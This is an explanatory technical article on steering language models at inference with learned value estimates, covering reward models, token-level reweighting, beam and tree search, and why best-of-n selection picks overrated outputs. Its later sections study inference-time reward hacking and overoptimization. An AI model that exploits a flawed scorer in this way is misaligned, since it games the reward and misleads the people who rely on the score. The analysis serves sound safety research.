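# Safety risks of steering language models with learned value estimates at inference

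## Reward models, value estimates and generation at inference

Value-guided decoding steers a language model while it generates a response. A second trained model scores the unfinished response, and the scores influence which words or reasoning steps are kept. The language model's weights don't change. Researchers use the technique to improve accuracy on mathematics problems and to keep a chatbot's replies harmless. The safety risks arise because the second model only estimates quality and is sometimes wrong, so a procedure that searches for high scores can select text that the second model has overrated.

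### Writing one token at a time

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a sampling procedure draws one, and the calculation starts again with the new token added. The probability of a whole sequence is therefore a product, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write as

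p(s) = p(s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁) · p(s₃ | s₁, s₂) · …

Suppose that after "The kettle is" a model gives "boiling" a probability of 0.5 and "on" a probability of 0.3. If the model samples "on", it might give "fire" a probability of 0.02 as the next word, so the continuation "on fire" has a probability of 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006.

A prefix is the prompt plus the part of the response written so far. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen et al., 2026) represents all possible responses to a prompt as a tree, with prefixes at the branching points and finished responses at the leaves. Best-of-n sampling generates n complete responses and returns the one with the highest score, so it compares only leaves. Beam search extends several partial responses in parallel and keeps the highest-scoring ones after each step, so it also needs scores for prefixes.

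The base model is the model whose output these methods steer without changing its weights (the numbers set by training). Elsewhere the term often means a model that has only had its first round of training, on raw text, but here it can also mean a finished chatbot.

### Finished responses, prefixes and steps

A reward model scores a finished response as a stand-in for what people want. Developers usually train one on comparisons. Liu and colleagues take an example from a public dataset, in which a user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the user preferred that answer. The reward model r learns to reproduce many such choices through the formula

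P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A response that scores 2 points higher than another has a predicted 88% chance of being preferred. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a score of 3 means nothing on its own. In much of the work on mathematics and safety, the final score is just 1 or 0, based on an answer key or a safety judge.

Half a response is a different matter, because the training comparisons contained only whole ones. An early steering method called ARGS applied such models to incomplete text anyway, and *GenARM* (2024) criticises the scores it got as inaccurate. What steering needs is a forecast. The true value of a prefix is the final score to expect if the base model carries on from there:

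V(prefix) = E[ r(finished response) | the base model continues from the prefix ]

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) builds its steering method on this quantity. When the final score is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, V is the probability that the response will end up safe. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) defines V this way. The value of a prefix is also the average of the values of its possible one-token continuations, weighted by their probabilities. If the next token leads with probability 0.7 to a prefix with value 0.9, and with probability 0.3 to one with value 0.4, the present prefix has value 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75.

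The value depends on both the prefix and the base model that completes it. The same half-finished proof might have a value of 0.9 with a strong model and 0.1 with a weak one that usually fails to finish it correctly. A value estimate is a learned approximation of the true value, so it also depends on the base model.

A process reward model (PRM) scores the steps of a piece of reasoning. PRMs were originally conceived to judge whether each step is correct. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) sharply distinguishes this from predicting whether the solution will reach the right answer. Suppose a solution to 17 × 24 splits it into 17 × 20 + 17 × 4 and then writes 17 × 4 = 78. The product is 68, so a good PRM should mark the step down. The value of the prefix may still be 0.3, if the base model corrects such errors in three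 continuations out of ten. On hard problems, every step so far can be correct while the value is close to zero, because the model is very unlikely to complete the solution.

Reward models and value estimates overlap in practice. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers can label reasoning steps by sampling continuations and checking the outcomes. These are value-style labels, even though the model trained on them is called a process reward model (PRM). The word "critic" covers any learned model that scores prefixes, regardless of how it was trained. A critic's training labels still matter, because a model that judges steps and a model that predicts outcomes make errors in different places.

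### Learning a value from rollouts

No one can compute the true value of a prefix exactly, because it has far too many possible continuations to list. Developers instead estimate it from rollouts, which are complete continuations sampled from the prefix. Suppose the base model finishes the same prefix 16 times and a judge marks 12 of the results as safe. The training target for that prefix is then 12/16 = 0.75. Developers repeat this for many prefixes and train a network to minimize the squared error (V̂(prefix) − target)², where V̂ is the network's output. The trained network can then score a new prefix in one pass, without any rollouts.

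Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, did almost exactly this for a safety monitor called StreamGuard. They sampled four continuations of each prefix from each of four models (two sizes of Llama 3 and two of Qwen2.5), had a separate safety model score all 16 between 0 and 1, and took the average as the target. Higher scores mean more harm, so a prefix with 12 harmless and 4 fully harmful continuations would get 0.25. Pooling four models makes the targets less dependent on any one of them, but the average might not match the true value for any particular base model.

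One rollout per prefix can also be enough. In one of the two training methods that Mudgal and colleagues study, the base model writes a single response, and its final score becomes the target for every prefix of that response. When different responses give the same prefix conflicting targets, the output that minimises squared error is their average. Mudgal and colleagues proved, under regularity conditions, that this training converges to a stationary point of the same loss that the true values would define, provided the responses come from the base model. Kavumba and colleagues reject copying the final label backwards because a harmful reply that opens with "The" teaches the network that "The" is dangerous. Many harmless replies also open with "The", and their targets offset the harmful one, but the objection still applies to unusual prefixes, which few responses share.

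*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes two ways developers turn the rollouts into step labels for PRMs. Soft estimation uses the share of continuations that reach the correct answer. Hard estimation gives a 1 if at least one does. If 12 of 16 continuations succeed, the soft label is 0.75 and the hard label is 1; if only one succeeds, the soft label drops to 0.06 but the hard label is still 1. The hard label is therefore closer to a measure of whether the correct answer is still reachable from a step than of whether the step is correct.

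### Where the estimate is wrong

Sampling noise is the easiest error to quantify. If a prefix has a true value of 0.75, the standard error of a 16-rollout target is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 16), or about 0.11. Reducing it to 0.01 would take 1,875 rollouts for that one prefix. The problem is worse for rare harms. If one continuation in a hundred is harmful, 16 rollouts will miss the harm 85% of the time. Training a network on many prefixes averages out much of this noise, but only where the prefixes are similar.

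More rollouts reduce the error from finite samples, but *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) names two other sources of error: the network may be unable to represent the true value function, and the optimizer may fail to find the best fit. PRMs that judge individual steps have a further problem, because rollout labels don't directly measure whether a step is correct. *SCAN* (2025) attributes much of the noise in these labels to the model that completes the solutions, which can make its own mistakes and fail even from a correct step. Such failures distort a judgement of the step's correctness, but a value estimate is supposed to reflect the base model's mistakes.

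Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of the mismatch by training one PRM on about 860,000 rollout-labelled samples and another on 264,000 samples labelled by people. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution, the rollout-trained PRM had an F1 score of 40.1 and the human-trained one 56.5 (F1 here combines accuracy on flawed and on sound solutions, with a maximum of 100). When the task was to pick the best of eight finished answers, the rollout-trained PRM did better, with an average accuracy of 65.9% against 64.9%. That difference is small, but the pattern is what one would expect if a PRM learns more about outcomes than about soundness from rollouts.

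Training data can also make a critic too optimistic. A wrong solution often contains several correct steps before its first error, so steps labelled correct can outnumber those labelled incorrect even in solutions that fail. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) gives this as one reason current PRMs often assign high scores to plausible but incorrect steps.

PRM scores can also be inaccurate on prefixes unlike those in training. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) read the scores of a strong open PRM as probabilities of success and checked them against rollouts. For solutions written by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average gap between predicted and observed success was 0.10 on MATH500, a familiar type of benchmark, and 0.35 on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a harder competition. For a Qwen model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the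 gap was 0.11 on MATH500 and 0.51 on the AIME problems. Most of the errors were overestimates. Some of the error arguably arises because the chance of success depends on which model finishes the solution, and the PRM isn't given that information. After Park and colleagues fine-tuned the PRM on rollouts, the 0.51 gap fell to 0.07.

Inflated scores need not harm steering by themselves because, as Park and colleagues point out, selection depends only on how the candidates rank. A critic that overrated every prefix by the same amount would still make the same choices. Their results suggest that the errors vary between prefixes, since standard corrections that shift or rescale all the scores together typically failed on the AIME problems. Steering may make the errors more uneven, because it leads the text towards prefixes that the base model would rarely write by itself, and the critic has had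 the least training on those.

### Measuring how far the output has moved

Any steering or training changes the probabilities of responses, and researchers usually measure the change with the KL divergence. In words, it is the average, over responses from the changed model, of the logarithm of how much more likely the changed model makes them than the base model does:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π₀(y) )

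Here π₀ is the base model's distribution, π is the steered or trained one, and the sum runs over all possible outputs y. The natural logarithm gives the divergence in nats. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical. If the base model gives two tokens equal probability and steering changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats.

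Small changes add up because the KL divergence for a whole response is the expected sum of the divergences at its tokens. Shifting an even choice between two tokens to roughly 66 to 34 adds only 0.05 nats, but an equivalent shift at each of 200 tokens adds about 10. Mudgal and colleagues limited their comparisons to values below 10 because, they write, models show significant signs of overfitting beyond that. KL divergence measures only the size of the change, not whether it was an improvement.

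### Training on a score and searching with it

The same score can act on a language model at two different times. In training, an algorithm generates responses, scores them, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Liu and colleagues give the usual objective as

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is the prompt, y the response and β the strength of the penalty. The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect: without it, the language model may drift far from its starting point and exploit the reward model's weaknesses. Once training ends, the scorer can go. Its influence, errors included, is in the weights and reaches every later response.

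At inference, when a finished model answers users, the base model's weights stay frozen and the scorer is needed for every response. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes training as a search for a single set of weights that does well across many problems, and search at inference as a search for one good response to the problem at hand. Einbinder and colleagues note that fine-tuning is expensive, can reduce a model's general abilities, and must be repeated whenever the objective or the base model changes. A scorer is more flexible because it can be swapped or switched off within hours, though it adds computation to every response.

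Training and steering at inference can target the same distribution. The exact solution to the objective above multiplies each response's base-model probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Training approximates this distribution by changing the model's weights. Rohatgi and colleagues show that a frozen base model could sample from it token by token if given exact values, in this case of the exponentiated score. With learned values, the sampled distribution differs from the exact solution, and the size of the difference matters a good deal for safety.

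One question is whether search at inference magnifies a critic's errors more than training against the same critic does. Both can lead to overoptimization, in which a learned score is pushed so high that the quality it stands for stops improving or gets worse. Search optimizes the output for a single prompt, which may be unlike anything in the critic's training data, while training optimizes over many prompts but changes the model permanently. A fair comparison has to control for a quantity such as the KL divergence from the base model or the amount of computation.

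A falling value estimate might also warn of harm before the model generates harmful text. Kavumba and colleagues use the fragment "To build a bomb, first you must", which contains no instructions yet, although its likely continuations do. A good forecast of safety should already be low at that point, early enough for a system to stop or change the response. But a critic that gives wrong estimates for prefixes during steering will also give wrong estimates when used for monitoring, so the warning may come too late or interrupt a response that would have ended safely.

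## How a value estimate changes what the model writes

Steering procedures differ mainly in how much text the base model writes between scores. Best-of-n sampling scores each response once, after it is finished. Token-level methods use a score at every token, and search over reasoning steps falls in between. Scoring more often lets the output depart further from what the base model would have written, but it also requires choices before the rest of the response is known.

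### Choosing among finished responses

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest procedure. The language model writes n complete responses, a reward model scores each one, and the user gets the response with the highest score. If four responses score 1.2, 0.4, 2.1 and −0.3, the user sees only the third. The reward model scores only finished text, which is the kind of text it was trained on. Because the selection happens after all the responses are written, a bad opening affects only the response that contains it.

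Picking one winner from a handful of samples can't move the output very far. Mudgal and colleagues use a known upper bound on the KL divergence:

KL(best-of-n ‖ base model) ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

The bound is 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 1.84 nats for n = 16. Reaching 10 nats would take at least about 60,000 responses.

Best-of-n sampling wastes computation, especially when the base model rarely produces the desired output. Rohatgi and colleagues prompted a small Qwen model for a one-sentence story without the letter "e", and only 6 of 10,000 samples passed their check. At that rate, best-of-n would need about 1,700 samples on average to find one success. Rejecting an "e" as soon as it appears takes much less computation.

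### Reweighting the next token

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, steer each token with Bayes' rule. Suppose the finished text should have some attribute a, such as being formal. Then

P(token | prefix, a) ∝ P(token | prefix) × P(a | prefix + token)

The base model supplies the first factor, and a small classifier supplies the second. The classifier is trained on prefixes labelled by whether the finished text had the attribute, so its output is a value estimate for a score of 1 if the text has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. At each position, the procedure extends the prefix with each of the base model's 200 most likely tokens and runs the classifier on each result. It then multiplies the two probabilities for each token, rescales the products to sum to 1, and samples a token.

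The classifier makes predictions about the finished text, so it can favour a word that only becomes useful later. Yang and Klein tested this by having the system complete the closing couplets of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. One couplet needed a ten-syllable line rhyming with "fear". After seven syllables the system wrote "pretty", which doesn't rhyme with "fear" but left one syllable for "clear". The steered model met the requirements for metre, rhyme and sentence ending 44% of the time, while the same GPT-2 model without steering never did. An automatic grammar score fell from 0.52 to 0.44, so the constraint reduced fluency somewhat.

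Bayes' rule has no setting for how hard to steer. Yang and Klein point out that one could scale the classifier's output up or down, but the result would no longer follow from the rule, and they leave it alone. Controlled Decoding, the method of Mudgal and colleagues, makes the strength explicit:

new probability of token ∝ P(token | prefix) × e^(λ · V(prefix + token))

The exponential tilt multiplies the base model's probability for each token by exp(λ × value), then rescales the results to sum to one. When λ = 0, the base model's probabilities are unchanged, and as λ grows, probability concentrates on the tokens with the highest values. Only differences in value matter, because adding the same amount to every value multiplies all the weights by the same factor, which the rescaling cancels. Mudgal and colleagues proved that, at each token, the tilt is the unique distribution that maximizes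 λ times the expected gain in value minus the KL divergence from the base model.

In a blockwise version of this method, the base model writes K candidate blocks of M tokens, the critic scores the prefix extended by each block, and the highest-scoring block becomes part of the response. This version reached the same reward as best-of-n with up to ten times fewer candidates, and a user can start reading after the first block. It also moves the output further from the base model for a given number of candidates. The KL bound for best-of-n applies once per block, so choosing among 4 candidates for each 20-token block of a 200-token response gives a bound of 6.4 nats, compared with 0.64 for choosing once among 4 full responses.

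Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, add the score instead of multiplying by it:

s(token) = LM(token | prefix) + w · r(prefix + token)

LM is the base model's output for the token, r is an ordinary reward model applied to the unfinished text, and w is a weight. The procedure computes s for the k most likely tokens and picks the token with the highest s. A second version samples among the k tokens, with probabilities that rise exponentially with s. Einbinder and colleagues read LM as the token's probability. If LM is instead the log probability, the sampling version at temperature 1 is an exponential tilt with λ = w, restricted to those k tokens.

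In the main experiments, on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, Khanov and colleagues used k = 10 and w = 1.5, so the reward model had to score ten candidates for every token written. Average reward was 19.56% higher than with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Because the same reward model did both the steering and the measuring, we can't tell from that figure whether the text was better or just suited the scorer. In a more independent comparison, judged by GPT-4, the steered responses won or tied 64.33% of the time. Raising w increased the average reward only up to a point, after which even this score, the one used for steering, began to fall. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a high weight favours short-term reward over the response as a whole.

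None of these token-level methods can take back a token once it is in the prefix. In the test without the letter "e", a model steered by a rule that only blocks the forbidden letter wrote that Vicky "wants to buy two hamburgars", presumably because it had already started the word when the rule blocked the normal ending. Later methods change parts of this approach. Value-filtered decoding removes low-value tokens and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged, and some algorithms can backtrack.

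### Three tokens and one changed value

Suppose a user asks about sleeping tablets and the reply so far is "You should". The base model gives "take" a probability of 0.6, "ask" 0.3 and "never" 0.1. A critic estimates the probability that the finished reply is safe as 0.60 after "take", 0.90 after "ask" and 0.85 after "never". The table shows the chance of each token, in percent, under each procedure. The last column repeats the calculation with the critic's estimate for "never" increased from 0.85 to 0.95.

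| Procedure | take / ask / never, with "never" at 0.85 | take / ask / never, with "never" at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 60 / 30 / 10 | 60 / 30 / 10 |
| Multiplication | 50.3 / 37.8 / 11.9 | 49.7 / 37.2 / 13.1 |
| Tilt, λ = 2 | 45.7 / 41.7 / 12.6 | 44.5 / 40.6 / 14.9 |
| Tilt, λ = 10 | 7.6 / 76.8 / 15.5 | 6.0 / 60.6 / 33.3 |
| ARGS, greedy, w = 1.5 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| Highest value only | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 100 |

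For multiplication, the three products are 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.36, 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.27 and 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.085. Dividing each by their sum, 0.715, gives the row in the table. The tilt at λ = 10 multiplies the same probabilities by e^6, e^9 and e^8.5 instead. If the values are right, the expected safety of the reply rises from 0.715 without steering to 0.74 with multiplication and 0.87 with the strong tilt. The KL divergence from the unsteered model at this token is 0.02 nats for multiplication and 0.63 for the strong tilt.

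The change of 0.1 has little effect under multiplication, where the probability of "never" rises by about one percentage point. Under the strong tilt, that probability more than doubles. Greedy choice by value switches from "ask" to "never" because the change reverses the order of the two highest values. ARGS, which uses probabilities here, doesn't switch because the score for "never" rises only from 1.375 to 1.525, while "ask" has 1.65. Even the maximum value of 1 would raise the score for "never" to only 1.6.

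Einbinder and colleagues derived a limit on this sensitivity for the tilt. If no value is wrong by more than η, the errors can shift at most a share tanh(λη/2) of the probability between tokens. With η = 0.1, this limit is 10% for λ = 2 and 46% for λ = 10. The table shows smaller shifts because only one value changed, whereas the worst case requires some tokens to be overrated and others underrated.

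### Why exact values would give exact samples

Rohatgi and colleagues give the rule by which a frozen base model could sample, token by token, from the ideal distribution for training with a KL penalty, which weights each response's base-model probability by e^(r/β). The rule needs the expected value of the exponentiated score:

W(prefix) = E[ e^(r/β) | the base model continues from the prefix ]

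In the ideal distribution, the probability that a response begins with a given prefix is the sum over all its completions. That sum equals the base model's probability of the prefix times W(prefix)/W(prompt). Dividing the result for a prefix with one more token by the result for the prefix itself gives the rule for the next token:

π*(token | prefix) = π₀(token | prefix) × W(prefix + token) / W(prefix)

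When this rule is multiplied across a whole response, each W cancels against the next, leaving only the base model's probability, the final e^(r/β) and the constant W(prompt). Together these give the ideal distribution. The same argument works when the score is 1 or 0 and the goal is to sample only from responses that score 1. In that case W is the true value V, and the rule becomes FUDGE's multiplication. With exact values, FUDGE would therefore sample from the base model's distribution restricted to responses that score 1.

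Steering a model with value estimates as it writes can take far less computation than drawing complete responses and rejecting most of them. With rejection, the expected number of draws can double with every extra token, even if no single token needs more than a twofold change in probability. With exact values, the work grows roughly in proportion to the length of the response, but in practice only learned estimates are available.

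The exponential tilt in Controlled Decoding is a slightly different rule, because it exponentiates the average score where the exact rule averages the exponentiated score. For a score of 1 or 0 and β = 1/λ, the exact weight is

W = 1 + V · (e^λ − 1)

When λ = 10, this is almost proportional to V. In the sleeping-tablet example, the exact rule would therefore give "take" about 50%, practically the same as multiplication, whereas the tilt gives it 7.6%. The exact rule accounts for the possibility that a reply beginning "You should take" can still turn out safe if steering continues. The tilt weighs each token as if the base model were going to finish the reply without steering, so it steers much more strongly right away.

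Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their token-by-token objective is more restrictive than the one for whole responses. Similarly, Einbinder and colleagues prove that keeping the expected value above some level at every step is enough to keep the average final score above that level, but is stricter than necessary.

### Searching over reasoning steps

For mathematics, the natural unit is a step of the solution, often one line. The simplest search samples several next steps, uses the critic to score the solution so far with each one added, keeps the highest-scoring step and repeats. This greedy search never returns to a discarded step, so if the critic gives a flawed second line the highest score, every later line builds on it.

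Beam search keeps several prefixes at each step instead of one. For example, it might keep 4 partial solutions and sample 4 next steps for each from the base model. The critic scores the 16 extended prefixes, and the search keeps the top 4 and permanently drops the other 12. All 4 can come from the same parent, in which case the search drops the other three approaches. At these settings, a ten-step solution takes about 160 sampled steps and as many scores. The search outputs the highest-scoring finished solution. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) points out that best-of-n is beam search with a single step as long as the whole response.

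*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (2024) compares the other methods with lookahead search, in which the base model continues each candidate for up to k more steps before the critic scores it. The search then uses that score to decide whether to keep the candidate. *LATTS* (2025) describes these continuations as deterministic, with the model always choosing its most likely token. Setting k = 0 gives ordinary beam search. The extra steps give the critic more text to judge, but generating them for every candidate takes more compute.

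Rohatgi and colleagues constructed a case in which beam search fails even with exact values, so a better critic would not fix the problem. In one version, the base model writes 20 random binary digits. Strings beginning with 1 always score 1/512. Strings beginning with 0 score 1 if their last ten digits are all 0, and 0 otherwise. During the first half of the string, a prefix beginning with 0 has a value of 1/1,024, the probability that the base model will write ten zeros in the second half. A prefix beginning with 1 has twice that value. Any beam search that keeps 512 prefixes or fewer has therefore discarded every prefix beginning with 0 by the halfway point, and it ends with a score of 1/512. Sampling by the multiplication rule with the same values achieves an average score of at least 1/3.

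The values in this example correctly forecast what the base model would do by itself, but the search chooses the second half instead of leaving it to the base model. If it had kept one string beginning with 0, its later choices would have found the zeros easily. Beam search of any width would find the best response if the critic gave the best score reachable from each prefix, but rollouts from the base model estimate the average score. Rohatgi and colleagues add that beam search does better than sampling in other cases, so this example doesn't show which method to use.

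### Tree search

Monte Carlo tree search keeps a record of the prefixes it has tried and uses the results to decide where to look next. Wei and colleagues describe four phases, which the algorithm repeats until it runs out of budget:

1. Select: starting from the prompt, follow the tree downwards, each time taking the step with the highest Q + c·√(ln N / n). Q is the step's estimated future reward, usually an average of its results so far, n is how often the search has taken it, N is the number of visits to the prefix before it, and c is a constant.
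2. Expand: at the edge of the tree, have the base model sample new steps.
3. Roll out: let the model continue from a new step to the end and score the result.
4. Back up: use that result to update the estimate for every prefix on the path.

The square-root term raises the selection scores of steps that the search has rarely tried. For example, suppose a prefix has 10 visits and c = 0.5. Step A has an average of 0.7 from 8 visits, and step B has 0.6 from 2. Their selection scores are 0.97 and 1.14, so the search tries B despite its lower average. If the rollout fails and scores 0, B's average drops to 0.4 and its selection score to 0.85, so the next attempt goes to A. Beam search might have permanently discarded B after one low score.

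A search can score a new prefix with a critic instead of a rollout, which saves writing out the rest of the solution. *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2023) trains a value network to do this. The paper's selection rule also multiplies the exploration term by the base model's probability for the step, so the search tries likely steps first. According to Wei and colleagues' survey, ReST-MCTS* scores every partial solution with a value model, while rStar scores only complete ones.

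A rollout checked against an answer key gives the search outside evidence, and enough rollouts will correct a wrong initial estimate. When the search scores new prefixes with a value network instead of using rollouts, it averages one model's estimates. If that model overrates a whole line of reasoning, further visits may reinforce the error. In Feng and colleagues' system, a learned model also scores the finished solutions.

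Only some variants of tree search can undo a decision. One of Feng and colleagues' algorithms, MCTS-α, runs a batch of searches, chooses a next step with a probability that rises with its visit count, and then can't go back before that step. Another, MCTS-Rollout, starts every search from the prompt again, so it can revise an early step until the budget runs out. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, MCTS-α generated about 560 tokens per problem and MCTS-Rollout about 3,400, compared with 98 for a single greedy solution. Both algorithms sample at most six next steps for each GSM8K prefix and then fix the list. If the right step isn't among them, further searching in that tree won't find it from that prefix.

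### External critics and models that reason without one

*Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) divides the ways of using more computation on an answer into internal and external. In the internal approach, the model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, as DeepSeek-R1 does. The external approach covers the methods above, in which a separate model chooses among samples or guides a search.

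Recent work on the external approach concentrates on mathematics, often with small models, because a critic can make a small model more accurate. *Taming Speculative Search* reports that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model using beam search and a PRM roughly matched a 32-billion-parameter one on three mathematics datasets. That paper is about running such searches efficiently on servers, while *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute with Mobile NPU on Smartphones* (2025) brings best-of-n and beam search to phones. The theory is still developing, and *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyses how the search depends on errors in the reward model. The other main use is safety. Einbinder and colleagues released their steering method in 2026 with an implementation for vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, and StreamGuard uses a similar forecast to monitor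 a response without choosing its words. All of this is research, and it does not show how many commercial products steer with a critic.

A model that reasons at length can also revise its approach, but it does so within a single response, without a separate scorer ranking the alternatives. It may write a wrong step and correct it a few lines later, leaving the wrong step in the text. Any errors the model picked up from a learned reward in training don't depend on how many candidates are sampled at inference. With an external critic, an operator can raise the number of candidates at any time, and each increase gives the search more chances to find text that the critic overrates. The two approaches can also be combined, for instance by generating several long chains of reasoning and having a reward model pick one, in which case both kinds of error can affect the answer.

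## Why choosing the highest score also chooses errors

A procedure that picks the highest-scoring candidate tends to pick one whose score is too high, even if the critic is unbiased and the procedure makes only one choice. The candidates may be tokens, reasoning steps or complete responses. A candidate can score highest because it is good or because it is overrated, and the largest overestimate grows with the number of candidates.

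### One choice among noisy scores

Write each candidate's score as

score = true value + error

Suppose one candidate is good, with a true value of 1, and its rivals are bad, with a true value of 0. The critic's errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. With one rival, the bad candidate wins if its error exceeds the good candidate's by more than 1. The difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of about 0.71, so this happens about 8% of the time. With fifteen rivals, a bad candidate wins about 40% of the time, and with 99 rivals about 68%. The critic is equally accurate in all three cases, but the largest error among the bad candidates averages 0 with one rival, 0.87 with fifteen and 1.25 with 99.

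*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun et al., 2025) compares the problem with choosing the highest score to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's worth.

The example adds only bad candidates. A larger sample from the base model usually contains more good ones too, and chance errors raise some of their scores as well. With ten good candidates and 150 bad ones, the same ratio as one to fifteen, a bad candidate wins only about 10% of the time. A larger sample can therefore produce a better winner even when the winner's score is more inflated.

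The same is true if quality varies continuously. When true value and error are independent and both normal, with standard deviations σ_V and σ_E and an average error of zero, the expected quality at a given score is

E[true value | score] = average value + σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_E²) × (score − average score)

If quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, on average half of any lead in score comes from quality. The highest-scoring of 16 candidates scores about 2.5 above average, of which 1.25 is quality and 1.25 is error. The highest-scoring of 256 scores about 4.0 above average, with 2.0 from each. With a worse critic (σ_E = 3), only a tenth of the lead comes from quality, but expected quality still rises with every added candidate.

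Researchers define overoptimization differently. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, apply the word whenever the reward model has any error, which would include the harmless cases above. Khalaf and colleagues use a stricter definition for what they call inference-time reward hacking. It requires a threshold beyond which true quality falls while the score and the KL divergence from the base model keep rising, which never happens when the errors are independent and normally distributed.

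### What a decline requires

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give a way to see when more candidates do harm. Rank the base model's responses to a prompt by score, and let Q(u) be the average true quality of responses at percentile u, where u runs from 0 to 1. The winner among n candidates falls at percentile u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so its expected quality is

quality(n) = ∫ Q(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du

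As n grows, the density concentrates near u = 1. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores nearly half the time. Best-of-n therefore depends increasingly on the top end of the curve, which barely affects an average measure of the reward model's accuracy.

Suppose that quality rises evenly from 0 to 1 with the percentile, except that the responses in the top 1% of scores are worthless. This is what the formula gives:

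| Candidates | Expected quality of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.81 |
| 64 | 0.51 |
| 256 | 0.08 |

The fault lowers the quality of a single random response by only 0.01, but it ruins the result when the highest-scoring of 256 candidates is chosen. If the fault were confined to the top 0.01%, nobody would notice it until the number of candidates reached the thousands.

Gui and colleagues proved that the curve of expected quality against n, the number of candidates, never has more turning points than Q, the curve of quality against score percentile. If quality never falls as the score percentile rises, adding candidates can't lower the expected quality. Adding candidates can lower it only if higher scores go with worse responses somewhere towards the top of the score range.

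Khalaf and colleagues had earlier described four possible shapes: steady improvement, steady decline, a rise followed by a fall, and a fall followed by a rise. Their Theorem 1 states that for any bounded true reward the curve is either monotone or has exactly one turning point, which is too strong. Suppose quality rises with the percentile up to the 90th, drops to 0 above it, and jumps to 1 for the top 0.1%. Expected quality then goes from 0.41 with one candidate to 0.50 with three, down to 0.05 with fifty, and up to nearly 1 with 10,000. The curve is guaranteed to have a single peak if Q has one, which may be common but is still an assumption about the reward model. An operator who stops at the first fall relies on the curve having a single peak.

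In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues trained small reward models on preferences generated by a larger reward model, whose scores served as the true reward. They scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs with a quarter of the preference labels flipped, true reward rose and then fell as n increased. In others, the small model's scores conflicted with the larger model's throughout, so any selection lowered true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a 2026 review of reward hacking, draws the lesson from this work that an imperfect score doesn't by itself determine how true reward changes with n.

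### Heavy-tailed errors

Q can turn down if very large errors are too common. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential, as with wealth and stock-market returns. Heavy-tailed errors change what can be inferred from an extreme score.

The table continues the example of good responses worth 1 and bad ones worth 0. It shows how many times more likely a good response is than a bad one to receive each score, under three kinds of error, each with a scale parameter of 0.5.

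| Error distribution | Score 2 | Score 5 | Score 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 403 | 66 million | 3 × 10¹⁶ |
| Laplace (exponential tails) | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom (heavy tails) | 7.4 | 2.4 | 1.5 |

If a bad response is worth 0 and a good one is worth 1, the bad response needs an error of 10 to score 10, and the good one needs an error of 9. If errors are normally distributed, an error of 10 is far rarer than an error of 9, so a response that scores 10 is almost certainly good. With exponential tails, each extra unit of error is less likely by the same factor, however high the score. With heavy tails, an error of 10 is almost as likely as an error of 9, so a score of 10 is weak evidence that the response is good.

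Gui and colleagues generalized this to errors that are independent of quality, when quality has an upper limit. With normal errors, the selected response's expected quality approaches the best possible as n grows. With Laplace errors, it levels off below that. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually returns to the average quality of a random response. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization of a measure is useless, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which form applies.

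Quality can return to average slowly as the number of candidates grows. In simulations with up to 512 candidates, Gui and colleagues found that quality clearly declined for t distributions with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at 512 candidates, although in theory it must eventually fall.

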